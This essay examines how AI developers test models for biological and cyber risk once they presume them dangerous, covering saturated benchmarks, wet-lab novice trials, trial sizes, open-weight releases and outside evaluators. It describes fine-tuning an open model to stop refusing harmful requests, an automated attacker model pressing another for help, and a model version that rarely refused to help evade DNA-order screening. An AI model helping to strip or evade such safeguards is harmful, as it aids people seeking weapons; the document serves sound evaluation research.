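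A shortage of time is a weaker explanation for what happened in 2025. If that had been Anthropic's only problem, it would not have replaced a two-day trial with a four-day one. Developers also have some choice over when they release a model. OpenAI held Astra back while it worked on the model's tests and safeguards, which suggests that a company can make time for this work when the stakes are high enough.

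That leaves designation and the move to the next threshold, which are hard to separate for large models. Once Anthropic decided to protect every large model at CB-1, it had less reason to study that threshold. But its models were also getting closer to the next one, and Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it was prioritizing tests that would help it judge that risk more precisely. Its biologists might have turned to the next threshold even if Anthropic had never designated Opus 4.

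Small models offer a better comparison because they aren't close to the next threshold. Nothing about Haiku 5.5 required Anthropic to focus on CB-2 instead. The company may have needed the same experts elsewhere, since they had been red teaming Opus 5.5 for its release the month before. But it could have run a human study at CB-1 and didn't.

Google DeepMind, which hasn't adopted the default, had human experts test its own inexpensive model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, that summer before placing it below the critical level. It still had to decide whether the model was dangerous, while the other two developers had already settled on safeguards and reported no expert testing of their inexpensive models. With only three companies to compare, the difference could reflect staff, budgets or what each company chooses to publish. Google also kept its safeguards on Flash regardless of the outcome.

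## Could better tests separate the models at a price worth paying?

However much a developer wants to know whether a small model is dangerous, it needs a test that can settle the question. If nobody can build one at a reasonable price, the obstacle to testing isn't weak motivation, and designating a model high-risk as a precaution sacrifices little information. Biology is the hard case because quick tests no longer settle whether a model can help a novice make a weapon. The largest public laboratory trial took eight weeks, cost $1.9m and turned out to be too small.

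### Why the quick biology tests stopped working

A few weeks after Anthropic began treating Claude Opus 4 as high-risk, the research group Epoch AI reviewed eight developers' biological testing in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025). It found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek did any. The other four relied heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a computer can mark. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

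Benchmarks are cheap to rerun, and outsiders can compare the results across companies and years. But most had become too easy for the models. Ho and Berg judged two of the three most common to be largely saturated, and Anthropic already considered the third, the Virology Capabilities Test, saturated too.

Models can do well on such tests partly because the questions leave out much of what makes laboratory work hard. In one set, the model has to find an error that the test's designers added to a published protocol. Someone trying to make a pathogen could look up the correct version, so a high score may mean little. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely justified in protecting Opus 4, because the tests made the danger plausible, though they gave no strong evidence of it.

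Anthropic later called this position a "zone of ambiguity". It couldn't argue strongly that a model's risk was either low or high, and the slow laboratory trial it supported didn't settle the question. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but its uncertainty left it with a weak case.

Harder questions can separate models again. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), from the research institute RAND, uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how difficult each question is and how sharply it divides strong test-takers from weak ones. Many questions no longer gave any information about recent models, but some difficult ones did. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) contains 149 new tasks based on changes that scientists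 had made to published protocols during real experiments. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%.

A test like this can rank models, but it doesn't show what score makes a model dangerously useful to a novice. If a large model scores 59% and a small one 40%, that threshold could be 30%, 50% or 90%. Finding it requires watching novices work with the models.

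### What happened when novices went into the laboratory

A wet-lab trial is an uplift trial that uses real laboratory equipment. It measures whether a novice asks useful questions, notices a wrong answer and has the manual skill to follow a right one. Much of that skill is "tacit knowledge", which people learn by doing rather than reading. Biosecurity specialists disagree about how much a novice's lack of it protects against misuse. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on that protection, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

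The first trials were tiny. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes one from 2024 in which eight people carried out basic procedures, some with Claude. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well. When most people succeed without a model, a trial can show little benefit from using one.

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had the same difficulty. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), they gave ten employees with no laboratory experience about three days to make bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet. By the end of a second attempt,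 for which an expert gave hints to people who were stuck, four of the five with the model had succeeded. The paper reports three out of five for the other group, but its counts add up to two.

With groups of five, either gap could easily be due to chance. Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that studies like theirs will ever be large enough for conventional statistics. They recommend recording in detail where people get stuck and how the model helps them, so that a developer can learn from even a small group. Those records could show the developer which answers to block, but they wouldn't give a firm basis for clearing a model.

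The research organisation Active Site attempted the conventional version on a much larger scale. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to a group with models and 76 to a group with only the internet. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025 to work on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. Active Site gave them goals but no protocols. The group with models could use any from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

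The main measure was whether someone completed the three central tasks, from growing cells to producing the virus. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio between the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

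Other measures were more favourable to the models. The success rate for growing cells was 68.8% with models and 55.3% without, just short of statistical significance. In an unplanned analysis that combined the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Even so, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

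The upper limit of 2.62 is below 2.8, the multiple Anthropic considered acceptable when it tested Opus 4. This doesn't show that Opus 4's risk is acceptable, because Anthropic's figure referred to the quality of written plans for getting a weapon, not to success at laboratory tasks.

Active Site's trial also couldn't separate the models. Participants could switch between Opus 4, Sonnet 4, the Gemini 2.5 models and several from OpenAI, and they got GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 when those came out partway through. The trial tested whether the AI of mid-2025 helped novices. Active Site would have needed a separate group of people using only one model to find out whether that model helped.

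The result also does not carry over easily to newer models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a study for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks, concentrating on the DNA task. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials as having requested the right pieces of DNA, but many of them had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 did.

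Bad advice from the models caused some of those failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If all 60 people had begun the hands-on work correctly and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This estimate is rough because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, it suggests that a repeat of the trial with current models could find a larger effect.

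### Who paid for the trial, and when

Active Site's trial is some of the best evidence against the view that developers lose interest in testing once they treat a model as high-risk. Its funders were the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers; Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics; and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Anthropic described itself as a co-sponsor in September 2025, when Opus 4 had been under precautionary protections for almost four months, and said the results would be important to its assessment of risk. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped design the trial.

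Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* announced that independent experts in biosafety and national security would review the results and control when they were published. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but neither had authority over the study's design. The companies had therefore agreed to support a study whose result they couldn't choose, on almost the same question as the one in CB-1.

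The timing makes this evidence weaker than it looks. Participants started about a month after Anthropic designated Opus 4, but the trial had taken much longer than a month to prepare. Ho and Berg point out that Anthropic had already stated in the Opus 4 system card that it had funded longer studies of laboratory skills. It probably committed the money while it was still deciding whether its models needed protection. Similarly, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) mentions that the company was investing in laboratory trials with novices while it prepared safeguards, a month before it first designated a model as High in biology.

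A second trial would be better evidence of what developers want to know after designation. METR (2026), in a post by one of the organisers of Active Site's trial, proposed running a trial about every six months. Nobody seems to have published another trial of that size since, and SecureBio and RAND had to rely on conversations with models that were more than a year old.

Money is probably not the main obstacle to running such trials. Active Site's trial cost $1.9m, which is less than the $2.9m that METR gives for LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology questions, but more than the estimated $0.4m for the Virology Capabilities Test. Six companies splitting the cost equally would have paid about $0.3m each. METR says the bigger obstacle is finding people who can run such a trial. Four people worked full-time on Active Site's for more than a year, recruiting participants, piloting tasks and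 getting ethical approval. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models appeared while the trial was under way.

An ambiguous result can still be useful. METR reports that the outcome surprised most specialists and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after the forecasters saw the results and one another's predictions. The forecasters also judged that if a future trial found that models made novices five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. None of these findings gave developers grounds to remove a filter.

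### How many people a clear answer would take

Small differences require very large trials. Researchers commonly plan a trial so that it has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size (its "power"), while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. If the true success rates in two equal groups are p₁ and p₂, each group needs roughly this many people:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

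The two numbers in the first bracket come from the 5% and the 80%. Telling a 10% success rate from a 20% one requires 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or 196 people per group. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

| Success rates to tell apart | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 30% | About 30 |
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
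| 5% and 10% | About 430 |
| 20% and 25% | About 1,100 |

The last row applies to a developer that wants to know which of two similar models helps novices more. It would need about 2,200 people, more than 14 times as many as Active Site recruited. At Active Site's average cost of about $12,400 a person, that would cost $27m. The real figure would be lower, since many costs don't rise with the number of participants, but the developer would also have to find laboratory space for everyone.

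Active Site expected 18.8% of people to complete the central tasks without models and 40.4% with them. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. But the tasks proved so hard that few people in either group finished them. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Anthropic's and Los Alamos's tasks, by contrast, had been too easy to leave much room for improvement.

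The usual 80% standard may also be too low for deciding whether to remove safeguards. The invented developer from earlier would save $20m by clearing a model and lose $200m if it wrongly cleared a dangerous one. Suppose half of all such models are dangerous, a dangerous one triples a novice's odds of success and a safe one gives no help. If the developer ran a trial like Active Site's and cleared any model that showed no significant benefit, it would clear 95% of the safe models but also 27% of the dangerous ones. The expected saving would be about $12m and the expected loss $27m, so the developer would do better to ignore the trial and keep its safeguards. To be worth $2m, roughly what Active Site's cost, the trial would have to detect about 92% of dangerous models.

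A developer that understood this might decline to pay for a trial even if it badly wanted to know the answer. To get that answer, it would need a bigger trial or a more sensitive measure.

Trials can learn more from each participant by scoring how well people do rather than whether they finish. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in scores takes about 64 people per group. Anthropic's planning trial for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 used scores, which helps to explain how groups of 8 to 10 could give any useful indication. But groups that small can reliably detect only differences of about 1.4 standard deviations or more. Scores also bring back some of the doubt that laboratory trials were supposed to remove, because someone who gets through most of the steps and then fails hasn't made a virus, although they may be closer to making one next time.

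### Why cybersecurity is cheaper to test

A cybersecurity test can run entirely on computers. Nobody has to recruit novices or wait for cells to grow, and a program can check whether an attack worked. A tester can have two models attempt the same tasks 1,100 times each in the time it takes to arrange the computing power, and can rerun the tasks on the next model as soon as it exists. This is a large part of why OpenAI could settle its doubts about GPT-6 Astra in less than four weeks.

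The thresholds also make testing cheaper in cybersecurity than in biology. OpenAI's definitions of High and Critical in cybersecurity largely concern what a model can do by itself, so a test of the model alone comes close to measuring what the company needs to know. In biology, the lower thresholds concern what a person can do with the model's help, so the test needs human participants, who are the expensive part.

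A thousand attempts on one software flaw give a precise success rate for that flaw but little information about others, so testers need many different tasks. They also have to keep replacing tasks that models have solved or may have seen in training, which can mean buying more zero-days. Even so, the cost is modest for a company that spends billions on computing, so it would be a poor reason for a large developer to stop running informative cybersecurity tests.

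### Using trials to check cheaper tests

Developers may not need to run a biology trial for every model. METR proposes running occasional trials to learn what benchmark scores mean, then relying on benchmarks for the models released in between. Suppose a model that scored 40% on a benchmark barely helped novices in one trial, and a model that scored 60% doubled their success rate in another. A developer could then run the benchmark on a new model in an afternoon and conclude that it was probably safe if it scored 38%, or probably unsafe if it scored 65%.

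This works only if the benchmark remains unsaturated, which is why the newer, harder ones are valuable. It also requires trials of several individual models. Active Site's trial gives only one imprecise figure for a mixture of models, so nobody can yet draw the line between 40% and 60%. Testing a strong, a middling and a weak model in separate groups would be far more useful. METR suggests that adding a model to a trial is relatively easy once the participants and laboratory are in place, though each comparison still needs enough people.

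Waiting for the next trial also carries a risk. If the trial shows that a model is more dangerous than its score implied, the company will need to tighten the safeguards. It can do that when customers use the model through the company's own service, but not once it has released the weights for anyone to download.

A developer could also run an inexpensive check with the conversations from Active Site's trial, by giving a new model the novices' questions, including the badly worded ones, and seeing whether it makes the mistakes that held people back in 2025. If a small model makes most of them, it probably helps novices no more than the models in the trial did. That would be useful but not conclusive evidence for clearing it, because the trial did not rule out a considerable benefit even from those models. If the new model makes none of the mistakes, one obstacle is gone, but the developer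 still doesn't know whether novices can now do the hands-on work.

### Testing one model to learn about several

A developer can save more by choosing carefully which model to test. Developers already use a strong model's result to clear weaker ones. Conversely, if a company's weakest model gives novices dangerous help, its stronger models presumably do too. At CB-1, where Anthropic already presumes that its large models are dangerous, the smallest model would therefore be the most informative one to put in a trial. A clear finding that it is dangerous would settle the matter for the whole range, and it is also the model most likely to be safe enough to clear.

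If the smallest model passed, the developer could search for the point at which its models become dangerous. Suppose Anthropic could rank the seven models it released between June and October 2026 by how much they help novices. It could test the middle model, set aside the half of the ranking that the result settled, and then test the middle of what remained. Three conclusive trials would show which of the seven are dangerous. But run one after another at eight weeks each, the trials would take 24 weeks, longer than Anthropic took to release the models.

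Terra outperformed Sol on one of OpenAI's biology tests, which suggests that the ranking may not be reliable. Comparing models from different companies is even harder. Ho and Berg noted that outsiders rarely see how one developer's model performs on another's private tests, so rivals may learn less than they could from a trial of one company's model.

### Tests that could show a model is dangerous

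A test could also resolve a developer's uncertainty by confirming a danger instead of ruling it out. Large effects are fairly cheap to demonstrate in the laboratory. If a model raised novices' success rate from 5% to 30%, a trial of about 60 people would probably be enough to show it, fewer than half the number in Active Site's trial.

A developer also has to set a threshold that a dangerous model could reach. In Anthropic's planning trial, the threshold for significant additional risk was five times the internet group's score of 25%, or 125%, as Ho and Berg point out. If the maximum score was 100%, no model could have reached it, however dangerous.

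*Biorisk-gym* (Dalal, Kasarla and Laino, 2026) is an attempt to build a rule-in test that doesn't need human participants. One AI model plays an attacker who keeps pressing another for help, and a third scores the answers. Three students built the test at a weekend event with $15 of computing credit, and they don't claim that it can rule a danger in yet. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.72 out of 1, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.46 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.05. These scores clearly separate the models, but mainly by how readily they helped. Refusing lowers a model's score, so a highly capable model with good safeguards can look harmless. To measure capability, a developer would have to test a version without safeguards.

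The scoring model also needs instructions on which details matter. Dalal and colleagues suggest identifying these details through human trials, by recording what information the successful novices received that the others didn't. A scoring guide based on those records would connect an automated test to laboratory results. It would also be a list of what an attacker needs to know, so few people could safely see it.

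Developers could also have trained scientists carry out a model's ideas. OpenAI did this with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio, using GPT-5 to improve a harmless procedure for copying DNA over several rounds of real experiments. This method removes the variation between novices, and a success shows that the model's advice can work in the lab. It doesn't show that an untrained person could have followed the advice, so it is better evidence of whether a model could replace an expert than of whether it could help a beginner.

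Three of OpenAI's newest tests also measure what the model can do without a novice. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the company's descriptions of them, and all three are exploratory. In one, the model must predict the results of 21 experiments that the researchers hadn't made public, so it can't have learned the answers in training. In another, it must invent methods for computational biology. In the third, an outside company's test, it must carry out simulated laboratory work. OpenAI was therefore still adding biology tests in November 2026, more than a year after its first High designation in that field.

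At CB-1 or High, a positive result would let the developer show other companies and governments that the danger is real, which Anthropic found it couldn't do. It wouldn't change the developer's own safeguards.

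## What is lost if the models are not separated?

Even if every model is well protected, knowing which ones are dangerous is useful for more than choosing a developer's filters. A government might act on that knowledge, or a company might use it to decide whether to publish a model's weights. It also matters who is harmed by not knowing, because a developer is more likely to pay for a test that prevents a loss of its own.

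### Blocked users

The loss is most visible among people with harmless questions. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology requests and passed them to a less capable model. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* reports that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update on 7 August cut these transfers to the less capable model by about 85% in the company's tests. The change mainly helps people who want to understand symptoms, interpret lab results or learn biology, and lets healthcare professionals use the model for more clinical work.

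Anthropic did this by separating requests rather than models. Over several weeks, it rewrote the rules for what its classifier blocks, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5's launch by weeks or months.

For a model as capable as Fable 5, a better filter was probably a better investment than a better test. Anthropic says it found in its assessments that Fable 5 could give an attacker significant help, so a more precise test would have been unlikely to show that the model wasn't high-risk. Showing this for a small model such as Haiku 5.5 would unblock fewer harmless requests than it would for Fable 5, because Haiku 5.5's filters are already narrower.

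Filters are less useful where harmless and dangerous requests look the same. A scientist developing a live vaccine has to grow the virus it protects against, and an attacker growing the same virus can claim to be doing vaccine research. After the update, Anthropic still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists and drug developers could not use Fable 5 for their research.

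Anthropic's solution depends partly on knowing how its models differ. It sends blocked requests to Opus 5 because it judges that model to be weaker at biology and less able to help an attacker. Without tests that compare the two models, it couldn't know whether the fallback was safer. Anthropic also separates users by letting life-science researchers apply for fuller access through a verification programme, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

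Users bear this loss first, but they can complain or leave, so the developer has a reason to reduce it. In June, users objected to hidden limits on using Fable 5 to develop advanced AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. Even so, a later classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

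Patients waiting for new drugs have much less influence over Anthropic than its customers do. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how the company used its Mythos and Opus models for work typical of early drug development. At the time, Anthropic was still blocking life-science research in its most capable model and preparing an access programme for scientists. If the block delayed a useful drug, most of the harm would fall on people who had never used Claude.

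### A weak case for action by others

In its first safety policy, from 2023, Anthropic planned to use capability thresholds to persuade competitors and governments to act. By February 2026, it had concluded that this part of the plan had mostly failed, because its doubts about its own models gave it only "a weak external case" for asking the whole industry to take the same precautions.

This was one of three reasons Anthropic gave for restructuring its policy, along with political resistance to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the strictest requirements alone. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the industry. Some of the strongest protections may be impossible without collective action, so a persuasive case would be most valuable for those protections.

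Anthropic's public statements don't make the position much clearer. In August 2026, it told Fable 5's users that the model could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". A month later, its system card for the more advanced Mythos 5.1 said only that the model might cross the CB-1 threshold. The statements may refer to different kinds of attacker, but a legislator who read both could reasonably wonder how sure the company was.

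Supporters of safeguards can answer that other companies and governments have acted without proof. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and some companies have since added filters for biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers of advanced models to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic also says US federal policy has moved slowly because of politics, so a conclusive trial might not have changed that policy much.

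But those measures mostly require companies to have a process for assessing and managing risk. A government deciding how much to spend on screening DNA orders, or whether to restrict a class of models, would need to know how large the danger is. A precautionary designation doesn't show this, because a developer would apply the same designation to a barely suspect model and an extremely dangerous one.

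The safeguards also make it harder for outsiders to measure a model's abilities, which makes the developer's own tests more important to everyone else. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how two testing companies ran into this problem with Fable 5. Vals AI got refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Artificial Analysis found that an older model, Opus 4.8, answered in place of Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, most of them science questions. Artificial Analysis counted those answers, so its overall score for Fable 5 partly measured Opus 4.8.

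Governments and the public bear most of this loss. The developer bears a little of it, because a company that can't persuade its competitors to adopt costly safeguards has to compete with companies that don't have them. That gives Anthropic some reason to want a clear result, but a competitor could benefit from the same evidence without paying for it.

### Different safeguards under one label

Anthropic treats both Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1, but only Opus 5.5 has the broader safeguards that also restrict some biology research. The CB-1 tests would not have justified this difference. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5.5 scored close to Opus 5.5 on three automated tests related to CB-1 and on its index of general capability (167.9 and 169.1). Anthropic distinguished the models by assessing how much each could help develop new weapons. It judged Sonnet 5.5 to be well below Opus 5.5 and no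 better than Opus 5, and found that Sonnet 5.5 struggled with longer, open-ended research tasks.

Neither model reached CB-2, the next threshold, so Anthropic was using evidence about that threshold to adjust the safeguards that apply below it. This suggests that testing can still be useful when a developer treats every model as high-risk as a precaution.

However, Anthropic doesn't adjust its filters between models at the bottom of the range. It estimates that Haiku 5.5 is well below Sonnet 5.5 at developing new weapons, but gives both models the filters it used for Opus 5. The models also don't rank in the same order on every task. Haiku 5.5 did better than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on the part of one test that involves predicting the properties of RNA sequences, although it struggled to turn its predictions into new designs.

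Anthropic has a stronger commercial motive to discover that a model is overprotected than to discover that it is underprotected. If it applied the broader safeguards to Sonnet 5.5 unnecessarily, it would make a cheaper model less useful to biologists, who might choose a competitor's instead. If its safeguards on Opus 5.5 were too weak, other people would bear most of the harm.

### Releasing a model's weights

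Safeguards can't replace separating the models when a developer wants to publish a model's weights, because the developer's filters, account bans and monitoring don't go with them. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once the weights are public. The precautionary choice is therefore to keep the weights private, which also denies the model to people who would use it well.

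OpenAI faced this decision in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its pair of open-weight models. It had just treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without proof that it was, but it couldn't attach the same safeguards to a model that people would run on their own computers. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to find out what a capable attacker could do with the larger gpt-oss model.

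They first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. After a fairly simple round of extra training, it refused almost none and kept its general abilities. For biology, they trained it to search the web and to work through specialist questions, including protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges. They assumed an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but could spend millions of dollars on computing to modify it.

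The modified model still did not clearly match OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below High. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and scored lower on the rest. On four tests from SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 overall. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3 on the hacking challenges, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

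OpenAI published the model's weights after its internal safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company had also found that another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests.

This is the best-documented case of a developer paying to separate a model from the ones it presumed dangerous. The work included a new biology test, TroubleshootingBench, with a baseline set by 12 PhD scientists. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the training data were fairly small, the software around the model was simple, and some margins of error were several points wide. A better-equipped attacker might have got more out of the model.

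The two safeguards that OpenAI built into the weights themselves did little against this kind of attacker. Further training removed the first, the model's refusals. The second was to roughly halve the material from several biology datasets in the original training, but the resulting model did about as well on biology tests as a similar one trained without that reduction.

A test can be worth more to a developer when clearing a model allows its release. In the invented example, clearing a model saved the developer $20m, and a possible $1bn loss made the test worthless. If clearance instead allowed a release worth $100m to the developer, the same test would be worth $17.5m even with the $1bn loss. But if the developer expected to bear only $20m of the damage from a dangerous model, releasing the model untested would bring an expected gain of $90m, compared with $42m for releasing it only if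 it passed. A developer would pay for the test only if it wanted to release the model and had a strong enough reason to avoid releasing a dangerous one.

Public policy on open weights also needs these tests. In July 2026, the US government considered restrictions after the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the performance of leading US models. Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter opposing them, as Axios reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he disputed the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and wanted rigorous testing before release to settle such questions.

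That position requires tests that can identify which models lack dangerous capabilities. A regulator that presumed models were dangerous as readily as Anthropic does with Haiku 5.5 would block the release of any similarly capable open model, including harmless ones. If it presumed they were safe instead, it might allow the release of a dangerous model, which nobody could then withdraw.

The gpt-oss method would also be harder to repeat now. OpenAI could use o3 as a reference because it had already judged o3 to be below High. By July 2026, it was treating even GPT-5.6 Luna as High in biology without having settled whether the model met that threshold. If OpenAI wanted to publish a model like Luna, scoring similarly to another model presumed to be High wouldn't show that it was below High.

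Comparing a new model with those already public has a different weakness. Each new open model might be only slightly more dangerous than the last, so no single release seems to matter much even as the total danger grows. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider the absolute risk. They expected that even small open models might eventually reach High if progress continued.

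### A baseline for the next threshold

A developer may also need good measurements of its current models to judge whether a later one has crossed the next threshold. For example, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of versions of the model with different safeguards, including one with no biological safeguards. SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models rather than a clear jump in biological ability. It could make this comparison only because it had results for the earlier models.

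The comparison also exposed a fault in the safeguards. When SecureBio turned off the external filters on earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra, they still refused to help evade the checks on DNA orders, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused. OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

Comparing a new model with an earlier one has limits if nobody knows how dangerous the earlier one was. Suppose each new model scores 3 points higher than the one before on a test with a margin of error of 4 points. No single comparison shows a clear change, but after five new models the score has risen by 15 points. If the developer never established how far the original model was below the threshold, it can't tell whether the fifth new model has crossed it.

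The supporter of safeguards can reasonably reply that a trial of how much a model helps novices with known weapons would be little evidence of whether it could replace an expert on a new weapon. For CB-2, the useful baseline is how earlier models performed on CB-2 tests, which Anthropic still runs. Similarly, OpenAI could compare GPT-6 Astra with Sol, which it had already tested against the Critical threshold.

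Developers bear much of the harm from a poor baseline at the next threshold. If they overestimate a model, they may delay it or add expensive protections it doesn't need, and if they underestimate it, they may have to tighten its safeguards after release. A missing CB-1 baseline harms them much less. It is also easier to fix than a mistaken release of weights, since Anthropic could still test an old model as long as it keeps a copy.

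## What outside evaluators and regulators can do

A developer that treats every model as high-risk may stop finding out what its models can do, and may rely on safeguards that nobody has shown to work. Outside evaluators can investigate both problems, but they need a version of the model with the safeguards turned off to measure its abilities, and the version customers use to test the safeguards. Few laws or company policies clearly require a developer to keep testing a model that it already presumes to be dangerous.

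### Tests with the filters off and on

Before GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release on 26 June 2026, SecureBio gave it knowledge tests and had its own biologists question it. OpenAI turned off its external biology filters for SecureBio and supplied a "railfree" variant that also hadn't been trained to refuse. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol beat every model SecureBio had tested before on three of four knowledge tests, and beat every human expert on all four. It scored 68% on a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, about nine points above GPT-5.5. The biologists who questioned the railfree variant found that it gave experts meaningful help with work that could be used for good or harm, though it still needed human judgement.

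These results show that outsiders have tests on which new models can still outscore old ones. They don't show whether a novice could make a known weapon with Sol's help, so they couldn't settle whether Sol belongs above the High threshold in biology.

The test of the safeguards was more worrying. After the limited release, SecureBio ran BioTIER, a set of prompts that measures whether a model refuses dangerous biology questions and answers harmless ones. Sol answered 99% of the harmless prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%. OpenAI had designated Sol as High, but nobody could have known from that alone how much its safeguards let through.

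Outside testers can also find faults early enough for developers to fix them before launch, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra's missing refusals. It reported the fault on 30 October 2026, four days after receiving the model, and got a corrected version a week later, 11 days before the release. That was enough time to find and fix a fault in the safeguards, but an uplift trial with novices would have taken far longer.

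Safeguards can also change after a model's release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular repeats of the 542-prompt test. Between early October and early November, the share of hazardous prompts that xAI's Grok 4.7 refused fell from 88.5% to about 80%. The share for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had earlier risen from 46% to 74%. SecureBio attributes both changes mainly to the companies' filters rather than to the models. A system card describes safeguards at launch, so readers who relied on it would have missed these changes.

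### Government testers

A government has more reason than a developer to pay for tests that mostly benefit the public. The UK's AI Security Institute is known for finding jailbreaks that companies miss, but it also measures what models can do. CyberScoop reports that the institute tested a preview version of Claude Mythos on hacking challenges and simulated networks. The institute called the model a "step up" from Anthropic's earlier ones and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks.

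In biology, the institute has reported results from testing similar to the uplift trials Anthropic dropped. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a study in which non-experts tried to write a workable protocol for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of succeeding compared with those who had only the internet. The study tested only the written protocols, and Active Site's larger trial found no clear effect on completing the laboratory work. The protocol study still shows that organizations other than developers can compare how people perform with and without a model.

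CSIS recommends that the US Congress pay for secure cyber ranges, controlled biological facilities and access for independent evaluators. It also recommends that government agencies that buy frontier AI require repeated evaluations. This would give developers that want government contracts a commercial reason to keep testing models after they are designated high-risk, but only for the abilities the agencies ask about.

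### The missing assessment of Mythos 5.1

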